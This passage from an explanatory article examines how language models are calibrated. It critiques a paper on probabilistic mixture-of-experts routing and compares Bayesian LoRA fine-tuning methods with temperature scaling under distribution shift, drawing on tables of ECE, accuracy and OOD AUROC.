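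| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | Most overconfidence possible before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 74.6% → 74.0% | 0.252 → 0.015 | 0.254 |
| ARC-Challenge | 88.2% → 88.0% | 0.201 → 0.012 | 0.118 |
| SciQ | 85.0% → 88.4% | 0.223 → 0.013 | 0.150 |
| MedMCQA | 55.0% → 49.4% | 0.183 → 0.022 | 0.450 |

On OpenBookQA, the original model's accuracy and ECE add up to 99.8%, so its confidence must have been close to 100% on nearly every answer. With the Gaussian router, average confidence was within 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

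The other rows are less clear. On ARC-Challenge and SciQ, the original ECE is higher than overconfidence alone could produce, so either the model was also underconfident in some bins or the figures contain an error. The full results also include a maximum calibration error of 1.462, which must be wrong because the gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed 1. Accuracy on the medical questions fell by 5.6 percentage points, although Li and Wicker say the improvement came without a loss of accuracy.

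The paper's headline 94% reduction in calibration error comes from Granite on OpenBookQA. Across all 12 combinations of model and question set, the reduction ranged from 38% to 94%. The headline 38% gain in routing stability doesn't match any single comparison in the paper's tables. At the strongest noise level, stability rose by 66% for Granite and by 15% for each of the other two models.

All these ECE figures are for questions from the same dataset as the fine-tuning questions. Li and Wicker report no accuracy or calibration error on shifted questions, even in their appendices. Their results therefore don't show whether a probabilistic router reduces overconfidence outside the training distribution.

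### Did averaging cause the improvement?

The Gaussian router averages its routing probabilities before it picks the experts, so each token passes through only one set of experts. Li and Wicker chose this because running a different set for each of the 35 samples would have taken far more computation. But the Bayesian formula requires averaging the predictions of many models, which this method doesn't do.

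As the number of samples grew, the averaged routing probabilities would settle at fixed values for each input, making the router an ordinary deterministic one with a different formula. The low calibration error would probably persist in that limit, because 35 samples already average out much of the noise. If it did, randomness at the time of use couldn't be the cause.

The second round of training could also explain part of the gain. It lasted up to ten passes through the data and stopped early based on the negative log-likelihood of held-out answers, which penalises confident errors. It also trained the non-random correction δ. A fairer comparison would give the standard router the same training and stopping rule, without the noise.

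The experiments don't include ordinary temperature scaling either. The baseline called "Temp-Scale" applies a fixed temperature to the random choice of experts and doesn't rescale the probabilities of the final answer. It lowered Granite's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 74.6% to 71.6%, which ordinary temperature scaling can't do.

Li and Wicker did test OOD detection, with models fine-tuned only on OpenBookQA. The table shows OOD AUROCs for Granite.

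| Router and uncertainty score | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Medicine | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, entropy of routing | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 | 0.652 |
| Gaussian, entropy of routing | 0.615 | 0.652 | 0.692 | 0.677 | 0.659 |
| Gaussian, predicted variance | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 | 0.749 |
| Temperature, entropy of routing | 0.621 | 0.693 | 0.834 | 0.824 | 0.743 |
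| Temperature, predicted temperature | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.512 | 0.523 | 0.509 |

The best average, 0.749, is 15% higher than the standard router's. The 12% in the abstract matches only the ARC-Challenge column. There was no gain on ARC-Easy, which may be reasonable because its school science questions are much like those in OpenBookQA.

When both routers were scored by routing entropy, the Gaussian router was barely better than the standard one. Almost all of its gain came from using the predicted variance, tr Σ, as the score. The small network calculates this variance directly from the token's vector, without sampling, so the best score in the table is a deterministic function of the input. Li and Wicker compared these scores only with each other and with similar scores from dropout, not with the confidence of the final answer or a distance between hidden vectors, so it isn't known whether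 routing scores are better than either.

### Bayesian fine-tuning against a single temperature

Calibration under shift has had a more direct test in work on Bayesian fine-tuning. Averaging over all the weights of a large model is impractical, so these methods build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights W₀ and learns only a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain only 65,536. A Bayesian version learns a distribution over these 65,536 numbers instead of a single value for each.

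*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods with ordinary fine-tuning on the same models and data. An ensemble averages ten corrections trained from different random starts, and the dropout method averages ten passes with dropout left on. Laplace-LoRA fits a bell-shaped posterior around a finished correction. BLoB learns a mean and a variance for each number in A during fine-tuning, while ScalaBL, an earlier method from Samplawski's group, learns variances for only a few numbers per matrix. TFB adds as much noise to a finished correction as it can without noticeably worsening the fit to the training data.

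Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested on OpenBookQA and on university biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics questions from a corrected version of MMLU. The last two columns average the results for the five MMLU subjects.

| Method | OpenBookQA ECE | MMLU ECE | MMLU negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.056 | 0.218 | 1.24 |
| Single model, temperature scaling | 0.033 | 0.126 | 0.77 |
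| Dropout | 0.060 | 0.219 | 1.25 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.057 | 0.192 | 1.08 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.071 | 0.114 | 0.81 |
| BLoB | 0.033 | 0.149 | 0.89 |
| ScalaBL | 0.026 | 0.141 | 0.80 |
| TFB | 0.041 | 0.168 | 0.99 |

The single model behaved as the determinism thesis predicts. Its accuracy fell from 92% on OpenBookQA to an average of 68% on the MMLU subjects, while its ECE almost quadrupled. But the thesis also predicts that averaging will reduce the increase in ECE more than adjusting the temperature does. A single temperature fitted on held-out OpenBookQA questions cut the increase from 0.16 to 0.09, while the ensemble cut it only to 0.13 and dropout hardly changed it.

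Laplace-LoRA, with an increase of 0.04, is the only method in the table that did better than temperature scaling on this measure, but it may have done so by lowering confidence everywhere. After fine-tuning on ARC-Easy, its accuracy on that dataset was 96.3% but its ECE was 0.351. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, overconfidence can account for at most 0.037 of that error. The rest is underconfidence, so the model was severely underconfident on familiar questions. A method that lowers confidence everywhere can have a low ECE on harder questions even if it can't distinguish them from familiar ones.

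The results were similar for other model sizes. Averaged over five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ECE on the MMLU subjects was 0.245 for the single model, 0.209 for the ensemble, about 0.155 for both BLoB and Laplace-LoRA, 0.135 for ScalaBL and 0.127 for temperature scaling. With only about 100 questions per subject, sampling noise raises all these values, and the small gap between ScalaBL and temperature scaling may not be meaningful.

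The distribution shift in this test is also limited. University science differs from the elementary questions used for fine-tuning, but the pretraining data probably contained plenty of it. Samplawski and colleagues therefore consider such tests poor measures of OOD performance, and designed others.

### Where averaging did help

One of these tests presents randomly generated logic problems either as written formulas or as circuits drawn in text characters. Both formats require the same reasoning. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on formulas and tested it on circuits. The single model's accuracy fell from 85% to 63%, and its ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.126.

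Temperature scaling hardly helped, with an ECE of 0.123 on circuits. The model was already well calibrated on formulas, so the fitted temperature had little to correct. BLoB had an ECE of 0.028 on formulas and 0.079 on circuits, with similar accuracy to the single model. This is better evidence for averaging, because BLoB reduced calibration error on the unfamiliar format without increasing it on the familiar one. TFB had an even lower ECE on circuits, 0.033, but a higher one on formulas, 0.069, so part of its improvement on circuits may come from lowering confidence on everything. The ensemble's ECE on circuits was 0.135, slightly worse than the single model's.

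The benefit didn't appear in the opposite direction. When the same model was trained on circuits and tested on formulas, its accuracy fell by only one percentage point. Its ECE on the formulas was 0.092, compared with 0.086 for BLoB and 0.102 for TFB.

Another test added visual noise to medical scans. At the highest noise level, the single model's predictions had low entropy even when they were wrong, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. High entropy on wrong answers alone doesn't establish calibration, because a model that is uncertain about everything also has it.

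The size of the fine-tuning set also mattered. Samplawski and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on between 160 and 10,234 examples from Winogrande, a set of sentences in which the model must choose which of two names fills a blank. The table shows ECE on test questions from the same dataset.

| Training examples | Single model | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.264 | 0.132 | 0.252 | 0.126 |
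| 640 | 0.227 | 0.126 | 0.198 | 0.108 |
| 2,558 | 0.170 | 0.103 | 0.119 | 0.066 |
| 10,234 | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

BLoB's advantage over the single model shrank from 0.138 to 0.018, as expected if more data narrows the posterior. The single model also became much better calibrated, which left BLoB less to correct. BLoB had a lower ECE than temperature scaling at every training-set size, too. Temperature scaling may have been at a disadvantage, though, because the temperature was fitted on held-out questions from Winogrande's largest training set, which may differ somewhat from the test questions.

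Epistemic uncertainty can also help choose what a model should learn next. Samplawski and colleagues repeatedly selected ten unlabelled questions, labelled them and retrained the models. For the Bayesian methods, they selected questions with high mutual information, where the sampled models disagreed, and for the single models, questions with high entropy. On a task of matching graphs to equations, every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a better negative log-likelihood than the single models. Entropy can be high because a question is ambiguous, and labelling such a question teaches the model little, whereas disagreement indicates that another label could help.

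Samplawski and colleagues conclude that developers who mainly want a calibrated classifier should probably collect held-out data and fit a temperature. They recommend Bayesian methods mostly for subjects on which the base model is weak and for small fine-tuning sets.

### Fixed models can hedge too

Radial basis networks are deterministic but not confident far from their training data. Adding a "none of these" class with a suitable logit can also keep a ReLU network from being highly confident in its ordinary classes there.

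In the one-unit network, the extra class can have a logit of x² − 4. At x = 1, the edge of the training data, it gets a probability of only 0.005, and confidence in class A stays at 0.73. At x = 3, confidence in A is again 0.73, compared with 0.993 in the original network. At x = 5, the extra class gets nearly all the probability. The same approach works for any ReLU network, because its ordinary logits grow at most linearly with distance, while a quadratic grows faster.

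Li and colleagues' test of an "anything else" class showed that an extra class with an ordinary learned logit offers no such guarantee. The quadratic version can't detect an unknown animal whose picture lies no further out than the training pictures, and it rejects every distant input, including those the network would have classified correctly.

Even the effect of Bayesian averaging doesn't require any sampling. If the gap between two logits follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the averaged probability is approximately

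1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πs²/8))).

For the one-unit network with an uncertain weight, m is 9 and s is 5 at x = 5, so the formula gives 0.94, close to the true average of 0.95. The formula acts like a temperature that rises with uncertainty about the input. A model using it would still have to store how uncertain its weights are, but it would make one fixed calculation and return the same probabilities every time.

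The average of many models' predictions is also a fixed function from inputs to probabilities. A single network that closely matched that function would be about as cautious as the average. So a deterministic model need not be overconfident, although ordinary training does little to push a single network toward such a function.

Determinism isn't necessary for overconfidence either, because an average of several models can also be overconfident. The ensemble of ten Qwen3-8B models got 57.5% of the MMLU physics questions right, but its negative log-likelihood was 1.47, worse than the 1.39 it would have scored by assigning 25% to each of the four options. An ensemble with that accuracy can score worse than uniform guessing only if it gives some of the right answers very low probabilities. Its members all started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same questions, so they probably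 shared many of their mistakes.

These results are consistent with a narrower thesis, that using a single set of weights can contribute to overconfidence when training data are scarce and plausible models disagree, because it hides their disagreement. The improvement from BLoB on the logic circuits may be an example. But temperature scaling removed much of the overconfidence on the MMLU subjects without averaging, so a good part of the problem there was that the fine-tuned model's logits were too large.

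### The cost of averaging

Samplawski and colleagues used ten samples for every sampling-based method, and each sample required a full pass through the network. For a chatbot, this would mean about ten times the computation for every token it writes. Running the passes one after another kept peak memory close to that of a single model but made the methods much slower. An ensemble also requires ten times as much fine-tuning. Laplace-LoRA doesn't need repeated passes, but its memory use grew so quickly with model size that Samplawski and colleagues consider it hard to scale.

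Temperature scaling, by contrast, adds only one division per logit.

Probabilistic routing adds little computation or memory, because only the router draws samples. In Granite, the Gaussian router with the best calibration required 1.07% more operations and 1.15% more memory during a pass. The temperature router required 0.67% and 0.74% more. The abstract's figure of less than 1% extra computation holds for the temperature router and a simpler Gaussian one, but the version used for the main results slightly exceeds it.

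Both groups tested mostly multiple-choice questions, on models with no more than about 16 billion parameters. Long answers are harder to average because models with different weights would soon write different texts. Averaging their probabilities at every token keeps them on the same text, but gives a confidence for each token, not for the whole answer.
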